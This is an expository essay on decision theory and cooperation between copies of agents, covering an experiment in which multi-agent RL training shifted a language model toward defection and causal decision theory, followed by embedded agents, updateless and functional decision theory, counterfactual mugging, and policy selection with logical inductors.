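A defector's grade is higher than a cooperator's by 1 + 2/(n − 1), which is about 1.13 in a group of 16, however many of the others cooperate. One point of this is the point a cooperator loses by cooperating. The rest arises because an answer doesn't play against itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its partners than a cooperator does. The group's average grade, however, is k/n, so it rises with every additional cooperator.

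| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A lone defector in a cooperative group gets the best grade, so training makes defection more common. Training doesn't bring cooperation back, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets the worst grade. If all the answers in a group contain the same choice, they get the same grade and the group has no effect on training.

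The problem is how the training assigns credit. If the model cooperates with probability x, its expected payoff against a copy is 2x − x, or x, so changing the shared weights to make every copy cooperate more would raise the payoff. But the training credits each answer only with the effect of its own choice, holding the other 15 fixed, and by that measure cooperating always loses points. The experimenters could have rewarded cooperation by giving each answer its group's average grade and comparing groups with one another.

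In the pricing game at the first step, Kimi's reasoning went back and forth between dominance and Hofstadter's superrationality before deciding to hold its price. It also considered that the other instance might have a different random seed, in which case slashing the price "might be safer". The answers in a group are indeed separate random samples from the same model, so they are like twins that share a policy but explore independently.

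### From defecting to endorsing CDT

The calculation explains why Kimi learned to defect, but not why its opinions would change. Training reinforced whole answers, including the causal arguments that led to defection. The experimenters wanted to know whether Kimi would apply those arguments elsewhere.

They asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT. Its other answers mostly favoured updateless decision theory or its relative, functional decision theory, rather than EDT. They also used 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a benchmark of reasoning about problems like Newcomb's. Kimi went from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT on 24 questions, and moved the other way on 2. The net change of 22 questions was about 32% of those on which it had originally agreed only with EDT.

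The new opinions were not very consistent. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi said yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no all 20 times both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of the forum led it to reason its way back to cooperating.

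The experimenters present this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and chose a design that would produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general multi-agent training could create similar pressure, and models might get much more of that training, but the pressure might also be much weaker and noisier. Further training might easily reverse any resulting leaning toward CDT. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

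### Agents that predict their own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that can keep the correlation. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The paper's embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each specifying both the agent's policy and its environment, including any other agents. It updates these beliefs on its own acts as well as its observations, then chooses the act with the highest conditional expected reward, as EDT recommends.

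Suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, it and its partner each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. The two choices are independent within each universe. But if the agent cooperates, it is probably in the first universe, so the probability p that its partner cooperates is 0.82. If it defects, it is probably in the second, so the corresponding probability q is 0.18. The gap is 0.64, and the agent cooperates.

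This agent would soon lose the correlation. After one round of mutual cooperation, the first universe is 81 times as likely as the second. The agent then expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.90 if the agent cooperates and 0.82 if the agent defects. This gap of 0.08 is too small, so it defects. Its knowledge of the shared policy screens off its act, as in the previous section. Including itself in its model isn't enough to keep the correlation, so the result depends on which universes the agent considers.

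Meulemans and colleagues use the term functional similarity for the link between an agent's policy and its environment. They measure it by comparing the prior probability of a universe with what that probability would be if policy and environment were independent:

S = log [P(policy and environment) / (P(policy) · P(environment))]

If S is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The paper argues that positive values of S should be common, because agents may have a shared origin, such as the same base model, or may have found the same solution to similar problems. It also appeals to Occam's razor. A universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it more weight.

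### When a copy learns that it is a copy

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. The agents care only about the current round, so each round is effectively a one-shot game, but they remember earlier rounds. Each agent initially gives probability α to its partner having exactly the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the partner's policy being an independent draw from the same prior distribution. All the policies it considers are deterministic. The agents are in fact identical, so they always make the same choice, but they have to learn this from experience.

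Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the choices seen so far. A copy is certain to have matched the agent's choices, while an independent partner would have done so only with probability m. The probability that the partner is a copy is therefore

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This probability is also the correlation gap, because a copy will do whatever the agent does, while the agent's choice doesn't change what it should expect from a partner that isn't a copy. The agent cooperates when the gap exceeds one half, which happens when α > m/(1 + m).

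Before the first round m is 1, so an agent with α = 0.1 defects. Suppose m halves in each of the first four rounds. After three rounds of mutual defection the gap is 0.47, and after four it is 0.64, so both agents cooperate in the fifth round. They then cooperate forever, because m never rises as the history gets longer, so the gap never shrinks.

These agents therefore keep cooperating after they have learned their own policy. An agent may be almost certain that it will cooperate, but if it considers defecting, it concludes that the policy it shares with its copy differs from what it thought. The agent in the two-universe example would have attributed the same defection to chance.

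This makes cooperation fragile. Under the copy hypothesis, the agents can never make different choices, so if one defects by accident while the other cooperates, both will conclude that they aren't copies and defect from then on. If an agent's prior allowed for copies with independent accidents, it could still believe the two were copies after a mismatch, but it would lose the correlation once it knew its own policy well enough.

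### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The general theorem requires the agent's prior to give some positive weight to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a grain of truth. The agent's predictions of both its own acts and its observations then approach the true probabilities. The condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent. Adding the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses can change which policy is best, and the new best policy may not be on the list. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in general with a hypothetical, uncomputable device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The repeated game doesn't need such a device, because the agents end up either always defecting or defecting for a while and then always cooperating, and their prior includes both policies.

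The theorem also requires the agent to give every act a positive probability, so that all its conditional expectations exist. In repeated games where the players see each other's moves, such agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is a set of policies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own conditional expectations.
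- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict how the game will actually go.

Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can meet the two conditions. In the example, the twins defect forever if α is too small, and this is also an equilibrium. If the agents' priors treat their policies as independent, the theorem yields Nash equilibria, which in this game means defection. The argument that logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria predicted defection because it depended on a similar independence assumption.

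The second condition constrains only beliefs about things that happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents know the payoffs, this still rules out one agent cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and could be sure of at least 1 by defecting. But if agents also have to learn their rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium under some beliefs. For instance, an agent might wrongly believe that changing its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never change it and never find out that it was wrong. They suggest more active exploration as a remedy, but if twins explore independently, this could destroy the correlation that lets them cooperate.

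An agent can learn to cooperate even with the wrong explanation for the correlation. Meulemans and colleagues also consider an ordinary Bayesian agent that gives some weight to the possibility that its environment copies its choices. This agent can learn to cooperate under the same condition on α, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes its partner to cooperate.

### Beliefs about acts that never happen

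Once an agent is certain to cooperate, q, the probability that its twin cooperates given that the agent defects, is no longer defined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by giving defection a small probability and taking the limit of q as that probability shrinks to zero. Suppose both twins cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Then q is 0 however small ε becomes, so cooperating is best. If instead each twin defects independently with probability ε, then q is 1 − ε, which approaches 1, so defecting is best. In the limit, both sets of beliefs predict certain mutual cooperation, so observing that cooperation cannot distinguish them.

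Spohn (2007) introduced the idea in *Dependency Equilibria* because he wanted to show that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' acts follow a joint probability distribution, and every act that a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Spohn uses the same kind of limit for acts with zero probability. He had thought of the concept 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

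The prisoner's dilemma has many dependency equilibria. In one family, each player cooperates with probability x, for any x from 0 to 1. If a player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, the two acts must be equally good, so the correlation gap must be one half. This gives p = (1 + x)/2 and q = x/2, and each player expects 1 + x points. The family runs from mutual defection at x = 0 to mutual cooperation at x = 1, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player than mutual cooperation.

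Spohn also proves that if a combination of definite acts is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the players treat any departure from that combination as a sign that they are in the Nash equilibrium instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who considers defecting therefore expects its partner to defect too.

One objection is that each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, which would be a causal loop. Spohn replies that the correlation can come from a common cause, because something earlier may have shaped the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce both players' choices. He thinks the players can then choose to maintain this connection and cooperate, or to break it and defect. It isn't clear that they have this choice. If a player can break the connection alone, it can defect while its partner still cooperates,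 so the usual argument for defecting applies. If the players are exact copies with identical inputs, neither can break the connection alone.

Spohn's definition allows for cooperation but doesn't explain where the joint distribution comes from. Meulemans and colleagues partly explain this by showing how agents can reach such beliefs through learning. They also define a stricter equilibrium in which all the agents share a standard for judging what would follow from acts they never take. If agents start with the same prior and meet the theorem's conditions, their play approaches such an equilibrium. The agents then get the standard from their shared prior rather than learning it from experience.

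### Correlations that depend on the prior

The correlation an agent sees therefore depends partly on its prior, and experience may never correct it. Consider two pairs of exact copies in the repeated game, one with α = 0.3 and the other with α = 0.1. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.2 to policies that keep defecting for as long as the partner does, so that m approaches 0.2 as mutual defection continues. The first pair starts cooperating once m falls below about 0.43. In the second pair, each agent's confidence that its partner is a copy rises only toward 0.36, because two independent agents that always defect would produce the same history. The second pair defects forever, even though the agents are copies and have seen no evidence that they aren't.

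Experiments might not settle the question either. To compare p and q directly, an agent would have to cooperate in some rounds and defect in others. But if it chooses those rounds at random, it may learn only whether the two agents share their random bits. The agent could look at similar decisions made by other agents, but it would first need some view of which cases are similar enough to count.

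Differences in priors can also prevent cooperation between agents that are nearly identical. Suppose an agent with α = 0.3 plays one with α = 0.1, and m halves each round as before. Against an exact copy of itself, the first agent would start cooperating in the third round and the second in the fifth. When they play each other, the first cooperates in the third round while the second defects, so both learn that they aren't exact copies. From then on, each sees no correlation and defects.

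Occam's razor limits the choice of prior to some extent, since it favours universes with copies in them. But how simple a universe is depends on the language used to describe it, and two agents that use different languages can disagree for a long time. They could try to resolve this by sharing the reasoning behind their estimates and giving more weight to methods that had predicted well. This would help with facts that either agent could check, but less with what the partner would have done if the agent had chosen differently, because neither has a record of that. Some of the methods with the best records might also have learned the agents' policies so well that their predictions no longer show any correlation between the agents' choices.

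## Choosing a policy before taking the evidence into account

An agent that learns enough about itself can stop seeing its correlation with its twin. One remedy is to choose without using what it has learned. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a procedure of this kind, now known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The program treats every world it cares about as a larger program that may run S somewhere inside it. For each output Y it could return on input X, it considers how those worlds would go. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, giving each world its original weight instead of using X to work out which world it is in.

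If a world runs S twice on the same input, both runs return the same output, so S automatically takes the other run into account. Dai also counts the effects on any subroutine logically equivalent to S, even if its code is different. A component he calls "mathematical intuition" estimates these consequences, but he left open how it would work.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule as a conditional expectation. Let u be the agent's utility and o its observation:

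Act-based UDT: on observing o, take the act a that maximizes E(u | my policy responds to o with a)

The expectation uses the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it observes o. An EDT agent would condition on o as well. In 2010 Dai revised the rule so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once:

Policy-based UDT: choose the policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π), then follow π

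McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. The agent uses its actual input only after that, to look up the output the mapping prescribes.

### The twin game from the earlier standpoint

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing before it acts, so it compares only two policies. Suppose again that each twin independently departs from the shared policy 1% of the time. A policy of cooperating then earns the agent 1.99 points on average and a policy of defecting earns 1.01, so it cooperates. Independent exploration doesn't prevent this, because the agent conditions on the output of the procedure, which the twins share, and not on the act that its own random bits produce.

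When an agent conditions on its policy, its confidence about what its procedure will output hardly matters, as long as it isn't certain. If it gives the cooperative policy a probability of only 0.1%, the correlation gap is 0.98 when it conditions on its policy but 0.088 when it conditions on its act, which is far too small for cooperation. If it is certain that it will defect, the expectation given a cooperative policy is undefined. The agent therefore needs a standpoint from which it doesn't yet know what its procedure will output.

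For exact copies, then, cooperation results mostly from choosing policies instead of acts, and the earlier standpoint is needed only to keep both policies possible. The standpoint matters more when the agents are merely similar. Suppose two agents have a common origin that inclined both toward cooperating or both toward defecting, with equal probability. Each outputs a policy of either cooperating or defecting whatever it learns, and each independently follows its inclination 90% of the time. Then p is 0.82 and q is 0.18, the same as for the embedded agent that was unsure which of two universes it was in, and these values are enough for cooperation.

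Suppose the agent learns which inclination it shares with its partner. Its policy is then no longer evidence about its partner's, so an agent that conditions on what it learned considers its partner equally likely to cooperate either way, and defects. An updateless agent keeps using the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18, and cooperates.

A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so the prior can't belong to an ideal reasoner that already knows every consequence of its own code.

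### Copies with different labels

Dai replaced acts with policies because of a problem in which copies of an agent need to do different things. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. The copies each choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

An agent using the act-based rule has to estimate what its response to "1" implies about its response to "2". If it expects the two responses to match, both acts are worth nothing. If it expects them to differ, both acts are worth $10. The acts tie in either case, so the agent needs a way to break ties. If it uses alphabetical order, the other copy does too, so both choose A and get nothing.

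The policy-based rule compares four policies:

| Response to "1" | Response to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The best two policies still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies break it the same way, arrive at the same policy and then look up different responses in it. This requires them to list the policies in the same order, which copies do automatically but agents with different code might not.

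Demski and colleagues give an example in which the act-based rule can fail without any tie. An agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, learns that it is on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose it regards the other press as unaffected by this one and thinks it was red with probability r. Pressing red then has an expected value of $5r and pressing green $10(1 − r), so the agent presses red if r is above two thirds. An agent that compares whole policies presses green both times, because that gets $10 and no other combination gets more than $5.

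Labels can also appear in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a fair coin decides which twin is player 1 and which is player 2, and the twins choose their policy as if they did not yet know their labels. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points. If one defects and the other cooperates, each twin expects 1.5 points, because it is equally likely to get 3 or 0. If both defect, each gets 1. The best policy is therefore for both players to cooperate.

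But if a lone defector gets 5 points instead of 3, the best policy is for player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate, which averages 2.5 points. The twin that learns it is player 2 then cooperates, even though it knows that it will get nothing and that it would get 1 point by defecting.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows this disadvantage in a case with a single agent. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about this after the coin has landed tails. It will never meet Omega again and gains nothing by paying.

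Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100.

CDT and EDT agents keep their money. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that these agents are dynamically inconsistent, because they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. With warning, they could have committed themselves, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. Nesov rules this out by having them learn of the game too late.

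Omega doesn't have to predict perfectly. Let p be the probability that it predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and q the probability that it predicts payment if the policy is to refuse. Paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing 5,000q, so the agent pays if p − q is above 0.01. The twin game uses the same comparison, but with a threshold of 0.5.

An updateless agent's choice also depends on its prior. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability x and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − x) and refusing is worth 10,000x, so it should pay only if x is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying replied that the agent has met Omega and has no particular reason to expect No-mega. But this reply relies partly on what the agent has observed, and an updateless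 agent has to judge the chances of meeting each being from its prior.

### When an updateless agent uses evidence

Updateless agents still respond to what they observe, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent predicts the color of each ball drawn and earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls. This is the same probability Bayesian updating would give, although the agent doesn't update its prior.

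Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging that separates evidence the agent should use from evidence it should ignore. The agent loses $10 if it pays when the coin lands on one side, and can win $100 when it lands on the other. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same demonstration tosses, the best policy is to estimate the coin's bias from them and pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases the reward on how likely the agent was to pay across all the demonstrations it could have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay, because the coin is fair on average.

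An updateless agent can therefore behave like an ordinary one whenever its response to one observation doesn't affect what happens under the others. Twins can usually update on evidence about the payoffs in the ordinary way, but updating on evidence about what their shared procedure will output can destroy cooperation.

### Conditional probability or a counterfactual

The formulas above evaluate a policy by conditional probability, as EDT evaluates an act. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, uses a counterfactual instead. An FDT agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and considers what would happen if that function had a particular output. Anything else that computes the same function would then have that output too.

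Conditional value of π = Σ P(outcome | the procedure outputs π) · U(outcome)

Counterfactual value of π = Σ P(outcome if the procedure were to output π) · U(outcome)

An FDT agent cooperates with an exact copy because a single reasoning process determines what both will do. *Notes on “Can you control the past”* explains this in terms of identity, saying that an agent that exists in two places acts in both at once, and that until the two copies observe different things, there is no fact about which one is "you".

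The conditional version also cooperates with an exact copy, and it avoids LICDT's mistake of paying in XOR blackmail. The agent evaluates its policy as if the blackmailer's letter had not yet arrived. At that point the policy gives no information about disasters, so the agent can see that refusing loses less.

The two versions recommend different actions when the partner is similar but not identical. SMK (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that the counterfactual version defects in this case. Real agents have limited computing power and use various shortcuts, so they can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will rarely use the same approximation. They therefore compute different functions. If one agent supposes a different output for its own function, its partner's output stays the same, even though both functions derive from the same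 ideal.

The earlier figures apply here if the common origin is the ideal theory's verdict. Suppose that verdict is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, and each approximation independently agrees with it 90% of the time. The gap in the conditional version is again 0.64, so it cooperates. The counterfactual version holds the partner's probability of cooperating fixed, so defecting is worth one point more, as in CDT. If each approximation agrees with the ideal with probability a, the conditional gap is (2a − 1)², which exceeds one half when a is above about 0.85.

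A defender of FDT could assign probability s to both agents running exactly the same approximation. The counterfactual gap is then s, so the agent cooperates if s is above one half. SMK thinks s will be tiny, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference makes the two functions distinct.

That seems too strict for simple problems. Two calculators with different circuits still compute the same sum, and two programs can compute the same answer to a short game even if they approximate the ideal differently elsewhere. SMK considers a similar reply and answers that the agents would have to divide decision problems into easy and hard ones in exactly the same way. But an agent could consider the answer to this one game on its own. SMK's argument is more convincing for complicated situations, where neither agent calculates the ideal answer and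 their shortcuts affect the result.

A commenter on SMK's post questioned the premise that every difference in code calls for a separate function in the model. The commenter argued that people add logical facts to a causal model to get a practical tool for predicting what follows from their decisions, and that different agents may reasonably draw the model differently. An agent could then represent two similar procedures as one function. But the comment gives no rule for how similar the procedures must be, so whoever draws the model also decides whether the agents cooperate.

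*Anthropic Decision Theory*, which adapts updateless choice to puzzles about an agent's own existence and location, suggests another source for the link. It describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected that become true if the agents hold them. If two agents both expect their choices to match, and cooperate for that reason, their choices do match. But the agents need some way to arrive at the same belief, since two agents that expect no connection can both defect without seeing any evidence that they were wrong.

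SMK also considers having each agent imagine that it runs the ideal theory and that its partner's approximation is one of the theory's effects. Each would then seem to influence the other. But each would also expect its partner to imagine the same thing and cooperate, which would make defecting safe. Both agents reason this way, so both defect.

SMK acknowledges that two agents might approximate the conditional version so badly that they overlook the correlation between them, or might develop from such different starting principles that there is little correlation. The conditional version also works only while the agent is uncertain of its own output.

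The counterfactual version avoids that requirement but has a different problem, which Schwarz raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If a procedure in fact outputs defection, supposing that it outputs cooperation means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from the false supposition. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

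FDT needs a more selective kind of supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't worked out how it operates. Schwarz adds that it is unclear what the agent should hold fixed. For example, if it supposes a different output for one problem, the procedure's outputs for other problems might or might not stay the same. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility.

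### Is it rational to follow the policy?

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also rejects FDT's verdicts. In one of his examples, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing similar will ever happen again. FDT advises refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed, so refusing can't prevent it.

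Defenders of updateless choice reply that agents should be judged by how well their policy does before they know their situation. How strongly that favours refusing depends on how bad ruin is and how often the blackmailer misjudges people. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e and approaches only those it predicts will pay. Someone disposed to pay then expects to lose 1 − e dollars, while a refuser expects to lose 1,000,000e. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in a million. An updateless agent would pay a blackmailer who erred more often than that, so it refuses only when refusers are almost never blackmailed. Schwarz's objection still applies to the rare refuser who is blackmailed and accepts ruin to save a dollar.

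Schwarz accepts that FDT agents can do better in this sense, but denies that this settles what is rational. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay do better. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, anyone who can see the million gets a thousand dollars more by taking both boxes. SMK, who favours cooperating in the twin game, likewise thinks that no neutral measure of performance can show which decision theory is correct.

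The twin game gives the policy view firmer support than these cases do. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays loses money, and only an agent in a possibility that didn't occur would have gained. Two copies that cooperate each actually get 2 points instead of 1. Schwarz at first listed cooperation with a twin among the recommendations he called insane. He later withdrew the word for this case but still thought cooperation was the wrong advice.

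A small change to the mugging makes it work like the twin game. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either side, and one that never pays gains nothing. Yet once the coin has landed, refusing would save $100 whatever the agent would have done on the other side. The agent's two possible selves are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which an updateless agent cooperates with its other possible self by paying.

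In this version, a policy of paying leaves a CDT agent richer however the coin lands, so the agent benefits even if it objects that it doesn't care what its other possible self would get. The original mugging does require the agent to give weight to a possibility that it knows didn't occur.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the recommendations would seem less strange if seen as cooperation with one's past self. People often think they should keep a promise even after it has become inconvenient. The comparison makes paying Omega easier to understand, but the agent never made a promise. It would have made one if it had known about the game in time, and Schwarz and the defenders of FDT disagree about something close to whether that binds it.

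Schwarz also asks what kind of agent an engineer should build. An engineer who knew that someone would punish FDT agents for using FDT would build a different kind of agent. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. This design would make twins cooperate by changing what they want, so it doesn't help two copies that care only about their own points.

### Whether an updateless agent would keep its procedure

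A different test is whether an agent would choose to rewrite itself. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction would make itself take one box. Demski and colleagues give what they describe as proof sketches for several results about when updateless agents have no incentive to rewrite themselves. They say that a set of properties that is stable in this way "tiles", because it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

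All the proofs assume that the environment is fair. In the simplest result, this means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent produces it. This rules out Schwarz's example of someone who punishes FDT agents for being FDT agents. Given this assumption, a policy-based agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification and so has the same expected utility. For example, instead of rewiring itself, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted.

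Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation fixes everything the agent will ever do, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict. A powerful agent also couldn't realistically work out every response in advance.

They therefore turn to the act-based rule, under which an agent makes each decision as it arises. This rule gives the agent a reason to modify itself in problems like the one with the red and green buttons, where it would do better by choosing whole policies. One theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues object that the result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The agent trusts its later decisions because the theorem assumes that it already thinks they are good.

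In their most informative theorem, the agent reasons about a later choice knowing only that it will choose by the act-based rule. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one other observation. By a version of the fairness assumption, forcing itself to make a certain choice later is worth as much as leaving itself alone and happening to make that choice anyway. Forcing the choice therefore can't be worth more than the best combination of a present act and a later choice. The agent also expects its later self to choose its part of that combination, so it has nothing to gain by forcing the choice.

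Two further assumptions support that expectation. The first is that the later choice that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of choices, which rules out coordination problems between the agent's own decisions. The second is that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the principle that an agent shouldn't have to predict its later decisions.

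The theorems are about an agent's trust in itself. They don't imply that its partner uses the same procedure, or that two similar agents will recognize the correlation between them. They also take the agent's prior as given, so an agent with a poor prior could follow the rule and see no reason to change it, because it would judge any change by the same prior.

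## Choosing the policy from an early stage of reasoning

In the twin game, an agent learns about its twin only by thinking. An agent that knows the twin's program and has enough time can work out the twin's choice, even if it ignores observations.

Ignoring one's own reasoning is also harder than ignoring an observation. An agent that has seen a coin land tails can still say what it believed before the toss. It is less clear what the agent should have believed before it did any mathematics, because an agent that hasn't reasoned at all has no sensible opinion about which policy is best.

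Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy as if one had not yet done some of one's own calculations. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit values a policy of paying at $4,950, as it would with a coin. A logically updateless agent still pays when it has calculated the digit, Omega is asking it to pay, and it knows that the $10,000 was never mathematically possible.

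*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* counts the lack of a method for choosing a policy from an early stage of reasoning as a main obstacle for agents that use logical inductors to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It describes an agent that doesn't yet know some fact but knows that it will take a prize of 10 whatever the fact is. The agent might want to commit to taking a prize of 5 in one case, so it would rather run a different decision theory from its own. If the fact were an ordinary observation, the agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute for this step when the fact is mathematical, but it assumes a working theory of logical counterfactuals, which FDT also needs and doesn't have.

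### An early stage chooses and a later stage acts

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets by without counterfactuals. His algorithm uses an unfinished calculation as the missing prior. An agent that has n steps in which to think proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is far smaller than n.
2. It uses the inductor's beliefs at that stage to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act.
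3. It runs the inductor up to step n, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and takes the act that the policy returns.

Demski suggests f(n) = log n as an example. With logarithms to base 2, an agent with 1,024 steps chooses its policy after 10 of them, and an agent with about a million steps chooses after 20.

Let m = f(n), let E_m be the inductor's expectation after m steps, and let Π be the set of policies under consideration. The chosen policy is

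best(n) = the π in Π that maximizes E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = π ).

The formula uses x instead of n because n may be so large that the inductor has not yet considered any statements about it. At the early stage, the agent knows only that it is choosing for some problem x whose early stage is m. If f rounds the logarithm down, m = 10 covers every problem from 1,024 to 2,047. Choosing without knowing n loses little, because the policy can use the actual n when it runs.

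The agent can choose its policy early and still act on its later beliefs. For example, "take whichever act has the higher expected utility at step n" is a policy, and an agent that selects it behaves like the evidential agent LIEDT. At the early stage, the agent only has to judge which ways of using its later beliefs lead to high utility.

The agent also explores by occasionally picking a policy at random. It decides when to explore by consulting a sentence that the inductor can't predict at stage f(n), so the early beliefs give every policy some probability. But a calculation that runs for much longer than f(n) can predict the exploration. *Predictable Exploration*, the 2017 post that introduced this two-stage idea, explains that this predictability is useful because, if others can foresee which policy the agent will explore, the agent learns what happens when they expect it to follow that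 policy. An agent that explores unpredictably learns only what happens when its act surprises everyone.

The set Π must grow as n grows, so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must not grow too fast. If most of the policies were new at every stage, the inductor would have poor estimates of them, and the one with the highest estimate would usually be one it had overrated. With slow enough growth, traders in the inductor's market can identify the group of top-rated policies and profit by betting against them, which corrects the error.

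### A predictor weaker than the agent

The algorithm is easiest to follow in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor runs the inductor for only g(n) steps, fewer than the agent's n, and fills the opaque box with 10 points times the probability the inductor then gives to one-boxing. The transparent box again holds 1 point. The agent has time to repeat the predictor's calculation, so it knows what the opaque box contains before it acts.

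An ordinary agent earns less because it has this knowledge. Like LIEDT, it treats the content of the opaque box as a known number and takes both boxes. The predictor has less time but can still learn that the agent always does this, so it leaves the box nearly empty.

Now suppose the agent chooses its policy at step f(n), and f(n) is much smaller than g(n). If n is about a million, f(n) might be 20 and g(n) about 1,000. The predictor has time to repeat the agent's choice of policy, including any exploration, and it responds to the policy it finds. A policy that one-boxes with probability x therefore earns

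10x + (1 − x) = 1 + 9x,

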